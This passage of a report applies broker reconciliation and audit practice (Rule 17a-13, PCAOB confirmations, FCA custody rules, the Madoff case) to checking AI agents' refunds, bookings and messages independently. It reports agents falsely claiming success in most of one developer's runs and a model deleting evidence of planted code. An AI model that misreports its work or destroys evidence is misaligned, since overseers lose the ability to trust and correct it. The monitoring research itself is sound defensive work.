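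Other companies' systems rarely let an outsider inspect changes before they are saved. EffectMatch can control the request it sends to such a service and read back the result, but if it finds an extra change, it can only record the change and hold up the next step. In a test on GitHub, it reread five fields of an issue, such as its title and labels, after each update. It detected all 40 titles that the researchers had altered, but could not identify who had altered them. It would have missed any change outside the five fields.

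### Tests with injected faults

Zhang and colleagues worked out the approved result by hand for 12 public tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. In one, a customer who ordered a phone and a phone case wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled. The phone has arrived but the case has not shipped, so the correct result is to cancel the case, refund $35 for it and leave the phone order unchanged. One fault raised the refund to $36. The agent would still have cancelled the right item, so only a comparison of values would reveal the error.

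The researchers injected four kinds of fault into each task: a missing change, a repeated one, an extra one and a wrong value. Of the 48 combinations of task and fault, 39 produced a wrong result. The researchers ran each of these 39 three times, and EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs. The other nine combinations were repeated changes that made no difference to the final state, and EffectMatch accepted all 27 of those runs. It also accepted all 36 runs without a fault. With the comparison switched off, the system saved all 117 wrong results.

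A larger test covered 206 tasks, with 618 runs for each entry in the table.

| Method | Correct results in runs without a fault | Wrong results saved after an omitted change | Wrong results saved after a repeated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 618 | 354 | 138 |
| Discard the changes if a tool reports an error | 597 | 138 | 138 |
| EffectMatch | 618 | 0 | 0 |

Watching for errors caught many of the omissions but none of the harmful repeats. It also discarded correct work in 21 runs where the tool calls had recovered from an earlier error.

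Checking an action in advance can't reveal a side effect that its description omits. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol descriptions of 38 pairs of actions. The two descriptions in each pair were identical before execution, but one of the actions had a hidden, harmful side effect. The model approved both actions in 8 pairs and neither in the other 30, so it allowed 8 harmful actions and blocked 30 harmless ones. Comparing the results after execution classified every action correctly.

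These perfect scores partly reflect how the researchers set up the tests. For the 206 tasks, they ran each task correctly once and used the saved result as $A$. A company handling a new customer request has no such result to copy. The 12 hand-specified tasks are closer to real use, but the researchers chose requests that already contained all the necessary decisions. They also used a controlled environment, with local simulators for the business tasks and registered tables for the database tasks. They implemented only three of the 21 database tasks in the public collection they drew on. Several of the others required new functions or permissions, which the system did not support.

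The tests don't show how often EffectMatch would catch a mistake by a working agent. The researchers ran live agents 108 times across six of the tasks, and the agents reached the right result every time, so the researchers had planted every wrong result that EffectMatch caught. The experiments show that comparing complete changes with a correct specification works and can be fast. It typically added about a millisecond to the simulated business tasks, and checking the routes in the database added about 15 milliseconds. Writing the specification is probably harder than making the comparison.

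### Three different comparisons

EffectMatch compares what a company approved with what happened. Matching an agent's ledger with a processor's list compares what the agent recorded with what happened. The company can also check whether the ledger contains only what it approved. These three comparisons catch different mistakes. In each row of this table, the company has approved a single $25 refund.

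| What happened | Agent's ledger | Processor | Belief and world | Approval and world | Belief and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lost reply led to a second payment | $25 | $50 | Differ | Differ | Agree |
| The agent misread the amount | $250 | $250 | Agree | Differ | Differ |
| The agent lost its note of the refund | $0 | $25 | Differ | Agree | Differ |

Comparing belief with approval is the easiest check because it needs no access to the processor. It catches an agent that openly exceeds its authority, but it doesn't show whether the money moved, so it would miss the double payment.

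Comparing the agent's record with an outside record shows where the two differ. This check would not flag the $250 refund, because the agent accurately recorded what it had done. EffectMatch and the ThinkingBox tests would both catch that refund.

Comparing what was approved with what happened does not catch the lost note, because the customer has received the right amount and nothing needs correcting at the processor. But the agent's record still shows $25 as owed, so the agent may send it again. EffectMatch would block the second payment because each approval works only once. A system that checked just the final state after each task would not find the error until the agent had paid twice.

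If any two of the comparisons pass, the third must pass too. A company therefore needs only two of them to establish full agreement, and at least one must involve the outside record.

### How well matching transfers to agents

Matching should transfer well to payments, refunds, orders and bookings, because these have reference numbers, amounts and dates, and the other party usually keeps a list of them. The algorithm is simple enough for ordinary code to run after every batch of work, without using a model to compare records. Developers should probably give each intended action its own identifier before the agent acts, and keep that identifier through every retry.

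Other actions lack an identifier that both sides share. Emails, support tickets and software deployments had no field for the agent's key in Li's original set of services, and one social platform had no way to list the agent's posts. Matching on other details can sometimes work instead. When comparing shopping carts, EffectMatch matched newly added items by product details and quantity because the system had assigned them different numbers. This works less well when an agent sends ten similar emails to the same customer in an afternoon.

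For some actions, matching the two records doesn't show whether the agent acted correctly. Suppose an agent cleans up a customer database and merges 300 pairs of duplicate records. If the database log contains the same 300 merges with the right identifiers, the reconciliation will report no breaks, even if two of the merged customers, both named J. Smith, were different people. Comparing the result with an approved list would reveal the error, but the company asked the agent to do the work because it had no such list.

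## Obtaining evidence the agent does not control

Suppose an agent issues 40 refunds, then downloads the payment processor's list of refunds so that the harness can compare it with the agent's record. The download stops halfway, and the agent fills in the missing lines from its own record. The harness finds no mismatches, because for half of the refunds it has compared the agent's record with itself. To rule this out, the harness has to get the list without going through the agent.

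Securities firms apply the same idea to people. In independent verification, someone who neither holds the asset nor keeps the record obtains the evidence used to confirm a position. SEC Rule 17a-13 requires US brokers to do this every quarter, and auditors and UK investment firms follow similar rules.

### Counting and verifying under Rule 17a-13

The text in FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-13 and Related Interpretations* (2023) has five steps:

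1. The broker examines and counts every security in its possession.
2. It accounts for securities that are under its control but somewhere else, such as shares it has pledged to a bank, lent to another broker or not yet received from a seller. To do this, it compares the detailed records of these items with the totals in its ledger.
3. It verifies any of those items that have been in that status for more than thirty days.
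4. It compares the results with its books.
5. It enters any unresolved difference in its books within seven business days.

Steps 2 and 3 cover the same securities but use different evidence. In step 2 the broker looks only at its own paperwork, while step 3 generally requires something from outside. For example, a broker whose books show 1,000 shares of a company might do the following:

| Where the shares are | Shares | Time in that status | What the broker does |
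|---|---|---|---|
| In its own vault | 200 | | Counts them |
| Pledged to a bank | 700 | 3 months | Checks its paperwork and asks the bank |
| Due from seller A | 60 | 45 days | Checks its paperwork and asks the seller |
| Due from seller B | 40 | 2 days | Checks its paperwork |

The thirty-day limit saves work, because most late deliveries arrive within a few days and then become part of the count. An entry that is still open after 45 days is more suspicious, and Seller A may have no record of the trade. FINRA's *4522. Periodic Security Counts, Verifications and Comparisons* also requires brokers that hold customers' assets or settle trades to get position statements from most of their custodians at least monthly and report any differences to those custodians.

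Paragraph (d) of Rule 17a-13 requires the quarterly work to be done or supervised by people whose regular duties do not make them directly responsible for protecting the securities or keeping the records. Otherwise, a vault clerk who had stolen 50 shares could report a full count, and a bookkeeper who forgot to enter a sale could adjust the count to fit the books. The rule seems to let vault staff count the securities if someone independent supervises them.

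An agent that issues refunds would fail both parts of this test, since it can move the money and it also keeps the record.

A 1990 SEC staff interpretation deals with evidence that only looks independent. The LOANET service gave brokers statements of the securities they had borrowed and lent. The staff decided that these statements would not count as verification unless the counterparty, the firm on the other side of the loan, had verified and signed them. The interpretation doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that a service can only repeat what its users have entered, while the counterparty knows whether it has the shares.

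Independent evidence also doesn't help if nobody reads it. In a 1979 letter, the SEC told the NYSE that a broker whose outside auditors perform the count must still ask promptly what they found. A company that sends discrepancies in its agent's record to a dashboard should likewise make someone responsible for checking the dashboard.

### How auditors ask outsiders

Auditors often check a company's accounts by writing to its bank or its customers, a procedure called confirmation. The current US standard for it is *AS 2310* (2023), from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies. The auditor has to choose the items to confirm, send each request directly to the outside party and receive the reply directly. If the reply goes to the company instead, the auditor must ask for it again. A spoken answer does not count as a response.

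The wording of the request affects how much a reply is worth. An auditor who wants to know whether a customer owes the company $5,000 has three options:

| Request | Wording | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, with the amount | "You owe $5,000. Do you agree?" | Good, if the customer checks before replying |
| Positive, blank | "How much do you owe?" | Often better, but fewer customers may reply |
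| Negative | "You owe $5,000. Reply only if you disagree." | Not enough on its own |

A negative request is weak because a customer who doesn't reply may agree with the figure or may never have opened the letter. A company that emails customers to say "contact us if your refund has not arrived" is in effect making a negative request. It will probably hear about many of the missing refunds, but a customer who received the money twice has little reason to write. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider such motives when they choose whom to ask.

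An auditor may send requests through another company's electronic service unless the audited company could override the controls that prevent tampering. Likewise, the output of a monitoring service between an agent and a payment system is not independent evidence if the agent can change the service's settings.

For cash and customer debts, the auditor can read the outside party's records directly instead of sending a letter. The standard gives the example of viewing an account on the bank's secure website. This is the closest match to what a company can do to check an agent's record, because code can query a payment processor in seconds without needing anyone to reply.

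### Keeping the two records separate

The FCA's *CASS 6.6 Records, accounts and reconciliations* covers UK firms that hold investments for clients. The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, is their regulator. Its rules describe three separate checks:

| Check | What the firm compares | Evidence from other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Internal custody record check | Its records of the assets it holds, and what it should be holding for clients | Not allowed |
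| Physical asset reconciliation | A count of certificates and other physical assets, and its records | Not needed |
| External custody reconciliation | Its records, and those of the custodians or depositories | Required |

The FCA bans outside evidence from the internal check because it wants the firm to keep its own records, separate from any it has received from third parties. If the firm copied the custodian's statement into its books every night, the external reconciliation would compare the custodian's record with itself and could never find a custodian's mistake.

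*LedgerAgent* requires every ledger entry to come from the outside system, so comparing the ledger with that system later shows little except whether something has changed since. A harness can avoid this problem by storing, for each action, both what the agent asked for, recorded before the request is sent, and what the outside system showed afterwards.

The rules also specify which outside party's records the firm should check against. If a custodian holds the asset, the firm uses the custodian's records. If the firm has not deposited the asset with anyone, it generally uses the records of whoever registers legal ownership. This suggests that an agent should check its record against the system whose record is authoritative. An airline's database is better evidence of a reservation than a travel site's confirmation page, because the airline decides who boards.

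Another provision requires firms that count their physical assets in stages to first document how they will prevent "teeming and lading", in which someone hides a shortage by moving assets between counts. Suppose an agent looks after two accounts that should hold $500 each, but $500 is missing. The checker looks at account A on Monday and finds $500. The agent moves the money overnight, and on Tuesday the checker finds $500 in account B. Both checks pass even though half the money is gone. A routine transfer could have the same effect without any intent to deceive. Reading both balances as of the same moment prevents this problem.

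The FCA is less strict than the SEC about who should do the checking. In guidance, the FCA asks for a person independent of producing or maintaining the records "whenever possible", whereas the SEC's paragraph (d) is a binding rule.

### The inquiry that nobody sent about Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with money from new ones. His firm was the custodian for its clients' investments and also produced their account statements. The SEC examined the firm in 2004 and 2005, after credible sources had questioned whether its trading was real, but missed the fraud both times.

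The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) describes how SEC examiners nearly requested trading data from a source outside Madoff's firm. The first team drafted a letter dated December 17, 2003, requesting the data from the NASD, the regulator that later became FINRA, but never sent it. The second team found Madoff "somewhat vague" about how the firm executed its trades but relied on what he told them.

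That team did contact Barclays, which Madoff had said cleared trades for the brokers in London. The bank replied that Madoff's firm had recently opened an account, which showed no recent transactions. It added that a British affiliate did have a trading relationship with a Madoff company. The examiners never contacted the affiliate.

In 2009, consultants for the Inspector General's office made the check that the examiners could have made. Kotz (2009), the Inspector General, told the Senate that the office had requested and obtained position reports for Madoff's firm from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps records of US brokers' holdings. The consultants compared these and other records with the statements the firm had sent to clients.

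| Comparison | Madoff's statements to one client | Outside record for the whole firm |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of 14 large companies held on January 26, 2005 | 35,682,300 | 90,200 at the depository |
| Oracle shares traded on March 14, 2005 | 1,643,600 | About 136,850 in NASDAQ's trade reports |

The client in the first row is Fairfield Sentry, an investment fund that placed its investors' money with Madoff. Its statements showed almost 400 times as many shares as the depository held for Madoff's entire firm. The gap was probably even wider, because most of the 90,200 shares at the depository seem to have belonged to the firm's separate business of trading with other brokers.

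The second row covers another client, the Kingate funds. The consultants checked 14 stocks over four days, and every time the funds' supposed trading was between 2 and 12 times the total that Madoff's firm had reported to NASDAQ. This evidence is less independent than the depository's, since the firm submitted those reports itself. But data from the National Securities Clearing Corporation, which clears and settles trades between brokers, gave a similar result.

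Comparing Madoff's statements with a client's books would have shown no discrepancies if the client had built its books from those statements. The depository's record was useful because Madoff's firm could not add shares to it by printing a statement.

The inquiry would have left some questions open. Madoff told the 2005 examiners that he traded for clients in Europe, which the US data did not cover, although the consultants thought the European market for these shares was too small for the volumes he claimed. On some days Fairfield's entire portfolio was supposedly in US Treasury bills, which foreign institutions can also hold. An examiner who asked only about shares on one of those days would have found no mismatch. The consultants also had incomplete options data, so they could not verify the options trading. The SEC Office of Inspector General concluded that the comparisons would have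 raised a serious warning and, with further inquiry, would probably have exposed the fraud.

Madoff's clients and their auditors would have needed special legal authority to make the trading comparison, because the trade data were available only to the SEC and a few market institutions. The report recommended giving SEC examiners direct access to such data. It also recommended that examiners contact third parties when they lack outside documents on important questions, such as who has custody of the assets.

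### What independence requires for an agent

The same principles lead to four requirements for checking an agent's work. Suppose a customer is owed a $25 refund on order 118.

1. The checker has its own read-only access to the payment processor.
2. Someone writes down what counts as success before the agent starts. Here, it could be that order 118 has exactly one refund, that the amount is $25 and that it went to the original card.
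3. The checker fetches the evidence directly from the processor. It does not accept a file, screenshot or quotation from the agent.
4. The agent cannot edit or delete that evidence, or change the success condition.

EffectMatch applies part of this when it bars the agent from supplying either the approved changes or the observed ones.

The checker can be a person, a model or, for a refund, just a few lines of code. Where its evidence comes from matters more than which of these it is.

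| Check on the refund | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A second model reads the agent's transcript | A report that contradicts the tool's replies | A tool that returned "success" without acting |
| The agent looks up the refund again | A missing refund, if the agent reads the result correctly | A misreading, or a look-up that the agent made up |
| Code looks it up with the agent's login | The agent's misreadings and inventions | A login to the wrong system |
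| Code looks it up with separate access | The agent's use of the wrong system as well | A mistake in the processor's record |
| Someone checks the customer's card statement | Money that never arrived | A refund that has not posted yet |

#### Separate access

Having a second model read the same transcript is useful, as FaithDetector's results on coding reports show. But it isn't independent verification, even if the second model comes from a different company, because that model is judging the same evidence.

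A checker that shares the agent's login can miss the agent's errors. Many payment processors offer a test system that imitates refunds without moving money. If a developer leaves a login for the test system in the harness, the agent will issue a refund there, and a checker with the same login will find it. The agent's record and the checker's will then agree, although no money has moved. The checker would catch the error if it used a login for the live system that someone else had set up.

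Some simple arithmetic shows how much a shared source matters. Let $p$ and $q$ be the chances that each record is wrong for reasons of its own, and let $c$ be the chance that a source feeding both of them is wrong. If these causes are independent of each other, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = c + (1 - c)\,pq$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 5% and the records share no source, both records are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If they share a source that is wrong 2% of the time, both are wrong in about 2.2% of cases, and improving either record cannot bring that rate below 2%.

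#### A success condition fixed beforehand

An agent that decides what success looks like after seeing the result can accept almost any result as success. In one developer's small test of browser agents, a login counted as successful if the final page showed a "Logout" link. Llama 3.3, an older model, failed 34 of 89 runs, typically by logging in and then clicking that link, which logged it out. In one such run, it cited the "Login" link on the page as evidence that it had logged in.

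The same developer ran each of two other models 20 times on each of four tasks and compared every final page with a condition that the agents never saw. In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent reported success although the page did not meet the condition, and it did not admit failure in any run. These rates are weak evidence about agents in general, since they varied widely between tasks and nobody else has repeated the test. But the method takes little effort, and nobody has to judge whether the agent sounded convincing.

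The condition still has to be right. "Order 118 has a $25 refund" would pass even if the customer had received two refunds. If the agent misreads the request and then writes the condition itself, the check will confirm the wrong amount. It's better for code or a person to take the details from the customer's request or the company's approval.

#### Evidence that the agent cannot change

An agent that issues refunds inevitably adds entries to the payment processor's list of refunds, but it should be able to add them only by making a refund, and it should not be able to remove entries. Payment systems often work this way, but mailboxes usually don't, because an agent that can send email can often also delete messages from the "Sent" folder.

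In the module-shadowing tests, a model deleted evidence of planted code, which shows why it matters to have evidence the agent does not control. An agent may destroy evidence even if it is only tidying up and does not mean to hide anything.

### Actions with no good outside record

Many agent actions aren't recorded in an outside source like a payment processor's list. Auditors have the same problem when nobody replies to a confirmation request, and the PCAOB requires them to find other evidence, such as shipping documents, signed contracts or a later payment. Companies can use similar evidence to check what an agent did, though each kind leaves something out.

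| Action | Substitute | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | An archived copy, or a reply from the recipient | Whether the recipient understood and acted on it |
| Editing a shared document | Snapshots from before and after | Who made each change, and changes that someone reversed |
| Arranging a delivery | The carrier's documents, or a count on arrival | The contents, if nobody opens the boxes |
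| Failing to act | A separate list of what needed doing | Anything missing from that list |
| Posting where the agent sees only its own view | A look from another account | Anything that this account cannot see either |

#### Messages

The mail system can copy every outgoing message to an archive that the agent has no access to. The archive proves what the agent sent, which the agent's "Sent" folder does not, but a spam filter may still have stopped a message on the way.

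A reply from the recipient is stronger evidence than the agent's own record, especially if the question doesn't include the expected answer. If an agent has ordered 50 laptops by email, someone can ask the supplier, "What quantity and price do you have for our order?" A supplier that misread the order as 15 may answer "yes" to "Did you get our order?", but it will probably answer "15" when asked for the quantity. The reply should go straight to the person checking, because an agent that manages the inbox could misreport it.

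Recipients provide the most useful evidence when they can see the result for themselves, which may partly explain why false successes were so rare in Advani's telecom tests. Their evidence is less useful when an error benefits them.

#### Shared documents

For documents and spreadsheets, the harness can take a snapshot before the agent starts and another after it finishes, then list the differences. This needs no cooperation from anyone and also shows edits that the agent made by accident or has since forgotten.

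If other people are working in the same file, the snapshots mix their changes with the agent's:

$$\text{after} - \text{before} = \text{agent's changes} + \text{other people's changes}$$

Suppose a stock sheet lists 40 chairs. The agent mistakenly subtracts 10, and a colleague adds 10 that have just arrived. Snapshots taken before and after these edits both show 40, but the correct figure is now 50. A version history that records which account made each edit would show the agent's change separately from the colleague's, provided the agent has its own account and cannot alter the history.

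#### Physical deliveries

A carrier's record can show that a parcel reached an address. The carrier has no reason to care what the agent believes, but it usually hasn't looked inside the parcel. If the agent ordered chargers when the company wanted laptops, the delivery record won't show the mistake.

Someone at the warehouse can count the goods as they arrive, much like the first step of Rule 17a-13. The count is more reliable if that person doesn't see the expected quantity first, for the same reason that blank confirmations can be more reliable. When the company sells goods, a customer's payment is some evidence that the goods arrived. However, payment may take weeks, and a busy customer may pay without checking the delivery.

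#### Omissions

If an agent overlooks a refund request, neither its ledger nor the payment processor's records will show a refund, so the two will match. Comparing them cannot reveal the error, and neither can sampling the agent's ledger, because the request was never entered there.

The checker has to start from a list of what should have happened. For refunds, this could be the original customer messages, which the mail system stores whether or not the agent reads them:

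$$\text{overlooked} = \text{requests received} - \text{requests paid} - \text{requests refused}$$

The subtraction should go item by item, as in the matching algorithm. The PCAOB describes a related use of confirmations to test whether a company has left debts out of its accounts. A supplier can report an invoice the company never recorded.

This works only if the list is complete. A customer who asked for a refund by phone won't appear in the email archive. Some duties also have no natural list. If an agent monitors a server for problems and misses one, there is no list of problems to compare its record against.

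#### Services that show only the agent's view

Some services show each account only what it has permission to see. An agent may publish a notice on a company site and see it there, even though a permission setting hides it from everyone else. It may also search a support system for duplicate tickets and find none because the duplicates are in another team's queue.

Looking at the page from an ordinary employee's account would catch the hidden notice. Checking the tickets requires an account with wider access, which an outside service may not offer. Without one, the company cannot check the tickets itself, just as Madoff's clients could not see the trade data. It can ask the service's administrators for a report, but without that report it should treat the agent's finding as unconfirmed.

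#### Samples checked by people

A person can often check things that code can't, such as whether an email quotes the right price or a summary matches the document. Checking everything would take too long, so people usually check a random sample. The FCA similarly suggests spot checks for physical assets, to confirm that the registered owner is correct.

If a fraction $f$ of the agent's actions are wrong and a person examines $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is approximately

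$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1% of emails are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 39% chance of including an error, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. Sampling therefore works well for detecting frequent mistakes but poorly for catching a single disastrous email. The agent must not choose the sample. The person checking also needs the original material, because a summary written by the agent would repeat the agent's misreadings.

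Some actions will remain unverified, and the PCAOB's standard has a useful way to decide whether this matters. An auditor may be able to skip further work on unconfirmed items if the conclusion would be the same even if all of them were completely wrong. Suppose an agent has sent 12 orders that remain unconfirmed, each committing the company to at most $200. A large company might accept the worst case of $2,400, but if each order could be for $20,000, someone should phone the suppliers.

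### How well independent verification transfers to agents

Independent verification should transfer very well to payments, bookings and orders, and in some ways it is easier there than it was for brokers. A company can check every refund with a short program that has read-only access, whereas auditors needed a team to count certificates in a vault and had to choose a few records to confirm by letter. The main work is setting up separate access and making sure the agent can't reach it.

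Paragraph (d) separates people largely because a clerk might steal or hide a mistake. An agent may have no such motive, but its record and the check on it can still fail together if both depend on the same login, tool reply or misread request. A different checker is therefore not enough, and companies should probably put more effort into separating the evidence than into finding a second model to read it.

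Verification works only partly for messages, documents and physical work. The available evidence can usually show that something happened, but much less often that it was the right thing, and an omission may leave no evidence at all. Where such an action could do serious harm, having a person approve it beforehand is probably safer than relying on finding the error later.

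## What to do when the records disagree

Finding a break does not show which record is wrong. Someone still has to find the cause, correct the faulty record and repair any harm without causing more, such as by paying a customer twice. Brokers have a routine for this, and most of it also works for agents.

### One break from discovery to closure

Suppose a broker's books show 100,000 shares of a company at its depository, but during the quarterly count the depository reports only 80,000. At $50 a share, the missing 20,000 are worth $1 million. The firm might handle this short difference as follows:

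1. A clerk logs the break with its date of discovery, the number of shares and their value.
2. The firm gives the break to an owner outside the trading desk. The trader who bought the shares may know most about them, but may also have a reason to prefer one explanation over another.
3. The owner looks for the cause and classifies the break as a delay, the firm's own error, the depository's error or unknown.
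4. The owner contacts the depository. Under FINRA's Rule 4522, both sides must resolve such differences promptly.
5. Once the cause is clear, the firm corrects its books with a new dated entry and leaves the old one in place.
6. If the break stays open, the owner passes it to more senior people as it gets older.

| Class | Possible cause | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The depository has not yet posted a delivery | Sets a date by which the break should clear |
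| The firm's error | A clerk entered a purchase of 20,000 shares twice | Adds an entry that cancels the duplicate |
| The depository's error | It credited the shares to another broker | Sends evidence and asks for a correction |
| Unknown | Neither side can find a reason | Keeps the break open and continues to investigate |

"Delay" is a tempting label for a disagreement because it requires no work, so it needs an expiry date, after which the label changes to "unknown". Correcting the books with a new entry matters because a clerk who instead changed 100,000 shares to 80,000 would remove the disagreement without explaining it, and nobody would look for the missing 20,000 again.

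### Two rules that stop firms forgetting breaks

Under Rule 4522, brokers that hold customers' assets or settle trades must enter every unresolved difference in a difference account within seven business days after a count. The entry identifies the security, the quantity long or short, and the date of the count. Any later adjustment must go through the same account, so the 20,000 shares stay visible until someone explains them. The current text includes an exception that FINRA (2026) proposed in August, but it only affects how often brokers need statements for certain fund investments.

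Under SEC Rule 15c3-1, an old break reduces a broker's net capital, which is roughly the firm's own money in a form it can quickly turn into cash. The rule requires brokers to keep a minimum amount of net capital. FINRA's *SEA Rule 15c3-1 and Related Interpretations* (2025) sets out how much of a short difference's market value a broker must deduct from that capital. The last column below assumes a firm that starts with $900,000.

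| Business days after discovery | Share deducted | Deduction for $1 million | Net capital left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 7 | 0% | $0 | $900,000 |
| 7 | 25% | $250,000 | $650,000 |
| 14 | 50% | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| 21 | 75% | $750,000 | $150,000 |
| 28 | 100% | $1,000,000 | −$100,000 |

A broker that holds customers' money or securities must have at least $250,000 in capital at all times, so this firm would be in violation on the 21st business day. The deduction is not a payment, and the firm gets the capital back if it finds the shares. It could also buy 20,000 replacement shares, but that would cost about as much as the full deduction. Because the rule uses market value, if the share price rose to $60, the deduction on day 14 would rise from $500,000 to $600,000.

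The regulator that examines the firm can extend these periods by up to 10 business days in exceptional circumstances. According to the Federal Register, the rule treated short differences more strictly until the SEC moderated it in January 1982.

Extra shares, called a long difference, cannot increase the firm's capital, and if the firm sells them before finding out whose they are, it must deduct their value. The firm also cannot offset short differences with long ones, so a broker missing 20,000 shares of one company gets no credit for 20,000 unexplained shares of another.

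Differences found in other reconciliations have their own deadlines. After receiving the statement, a broker has seven business days to resolve a difference with a depository, or 17 to resolve one with a bank, before it must deduct the difference.

### A procedure for agents

For an agent, the harness can do much of what the clerk and the owner do at a broker:

1. It stops any work that depends on the disputed item, while unrelated work continues.
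2. It rereads the outside record, after any expected delay has passed.
3. If an action seems to be missing, it retries only with an identifier that prevents a second execution.
4. If a retry is unsafe, or the action should not have happened, it reverses the action, compensates for it or asks a person to.
5. It corrects the agent's record with a new entry that gives the date, the cause and the evidence.

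The harness should also assign each break an owner, who should be a person if the amount is large. The agent can help investigate, but it should not be able to mark a break as resolved.

### Why "unknown" needs its own status

After a timeout, an agent may record an action as done or failed so that it can move on. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), which tests how agents decide whether to retry, shows how either choice can go wrong. The table applies its scheme to a customer who should get one refund, and shows how many refunds the customer gets in three situations that look the same to the agent.

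| What the agent does | The request ended without effect | The request is still on its way | The refund went through but is not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes success and stops | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Assumes failure and retries with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Retries with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the outcome open | 0 for now | 1 | 1 |

A wrong guess about whether a refund went through leaves the customer with no refund or two. Leaving the outcome open results in the same number of refunds as assuming success, but the item stays on a list and someone will come back to it.

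The table also shows why a good result doesn't prove that a retry was safe. An agent that retries without a key will sometimes be lucky, because the original request really had failed. Liu and colleagues therefore judge a retry by what the agent could know at the time:

$$\text{retry allowed} \iff K \;\lor\; \forall w \in W:\ \text{ended}(w) \land \text{no effect}(w)$$

Here $K$ means that the retry carries a key that protects the original request, and $W$ is the set of situations consistent with what the agent has seen and what the service guarantees. Without such a key, the agent may retry only if the first attempt has ended and had no effect in every situation in $W$. An ordinary search that finds no refund is not enough to establish this.

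In *Advanced error handling*, the payment company Stripe similarly tells developers to treat a 500 response, a general server error, as indeterminate, and not to retry with a new key until they have established the outcome of the original request. If the connection failed, Stripe's *Error handling* recommends retrying with the same key and parameters.

### Keys that expire and keys that agents confuse

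An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment only while the service stores it. Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. A harness that finds a refund missing on Friday and retries it on Monday could therefore issue the refund twice, even with the original key. The harness should store the time of the first attempt and refuse to retry automatically once the key may have expired. After that, it needs proof that the first attempt ended without issuing the refund before it tries again.

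Agents can also pick the wrong key. In one *RetryBench* experiment, the prompt gave the valid key and the rules for using it, but also included a second, invalid key. When the prompt labeled the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions, retried with the invalid one in 11, and left the other 19 unresolved. When the label was "Alternative key string", the model used the valid key 39 times. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time.

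These were single decisions on four software tasks, with the models' reasoning switched off, so they don't show how often agents confuse keys in practice. But there is little reason to leave the choice to a model when the harness can attach the original key itself.

### When the service does not accept keys

Without a key, an agent can wait until the first request must have finished and then check. Li proves that this works only if the delay has a known maximum. Suppose an agent always retries a failed request within an hour. A request that will take effect after two hours looks exactly the same to the agent during that first hour, so the agent will retry it too, and the customer will get two refunds.

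Li also measured how well waiting works and how long it makes runs take. When requests always took effect after 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking completed 99% of runs without a duplicate or an omission. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even a harness that waited an hour completed only 84% of runs without either error, and runs took an average of 50 simulated minutes. With keys that the harness attached automatically, 94% of runs had neither error, and runs took a minute and a half.

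If the maximum delay is unknown, the agent should ask a person. In Li's tests, when there was a fault and the service offered no way to look up the result, frontier models asked a person in 87% of runs and duplicated 13% of the actions. When they could look up the result, they usually trusted what they found and duplicated about 30%. The simulated person always knew the answer, but a real support desk may not.

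Some software libraries automatically retry failed requests without reporting the retries to the agent. These retries reduced the share of fully correct runs in Li's tests from 72% to 50%. Developers should turn them off for any payment that has no key.

### Reversing an action or compensating for it

An agent can repair some actions by undoing them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the usual method, called a saga, which splits a long transaction into small ones and gives each an operation that can undo its effects. For example, if an agent books a hotel and then can't get a flight, it cancels the hotel.

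A compensating operation may restore the original state only partly, as when a hotel keeps a cancellation fee. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorization for non-compensable ones. These include sending an email, which the agent can't undo, though it can send a correction.

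Compensation can fail like any other action. If the agent cancels the wrong booking, it has two errors to repair. *RAC* criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find the inputs for compensating calls, since the model may invent them. Code that copies the booking number from the log avoids this risk. The cancellation also needs its own key, so the agent can safely retry it if the reply gets lost.

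*Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back outside effects until it has validated the whole transaction, and keeps evidence of whether each effect is committed, aborted, pending or compensated. An agent's ledger should probably make the same distinctions. A reversed payment is different from one that never happened, because the customer may have paid a fee or seen both entries on a statement.

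Rollback tools are still uncommon in agent research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found any kind of rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### A missing refund and a duplicate one

In the earlier refund example, the processor's list showed refund R2 twice and omitted R4. Both refunds were for $25. Suppose the card records show that R2's customer did receive both payments, which rules out a filing error.

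For R4, the harness stops the agent from closing the customer's ticket or promising that the money has arrived. It keeps $25 of the refund budget in reserve and checks for R4 again after the normal posting delay. If R4 is still missing and its key is still valid, the harness resends the refund with that key. If R4 is missing and the key is no longer valid, the harness marks R4 as unknown and asks the processor whether the first request could still take effect. The ledger keeps its old entry for R4, and a new entry records how the mismatch was resolved.

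R2 doesn't need a retry or more waiting. The harness should pause other refunds that use the same code until someone knows why R2 was paid twice. It can then cancel the second payment if the processor still allows this. If not, a person can ask the customer to return the money or decide to accept the loss. The agent shouldn't quietly subtract $25 from the customer's next refund, since that would make another record wrong.

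| Date | New entry for R2 | Amount | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Refund sent | $25 | $25 |
| June 2 | Second payment found at the processor | $25 | $50 |
| June 4 | Customer returned the second payment | −$25 | $25 |

From June 2 to June 4, the extra $25 also appears in the difference account. If the company accepts the loss instead, the total remains $50, and the last entry records who approved the write-off.

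### Tracing an error back to where it began

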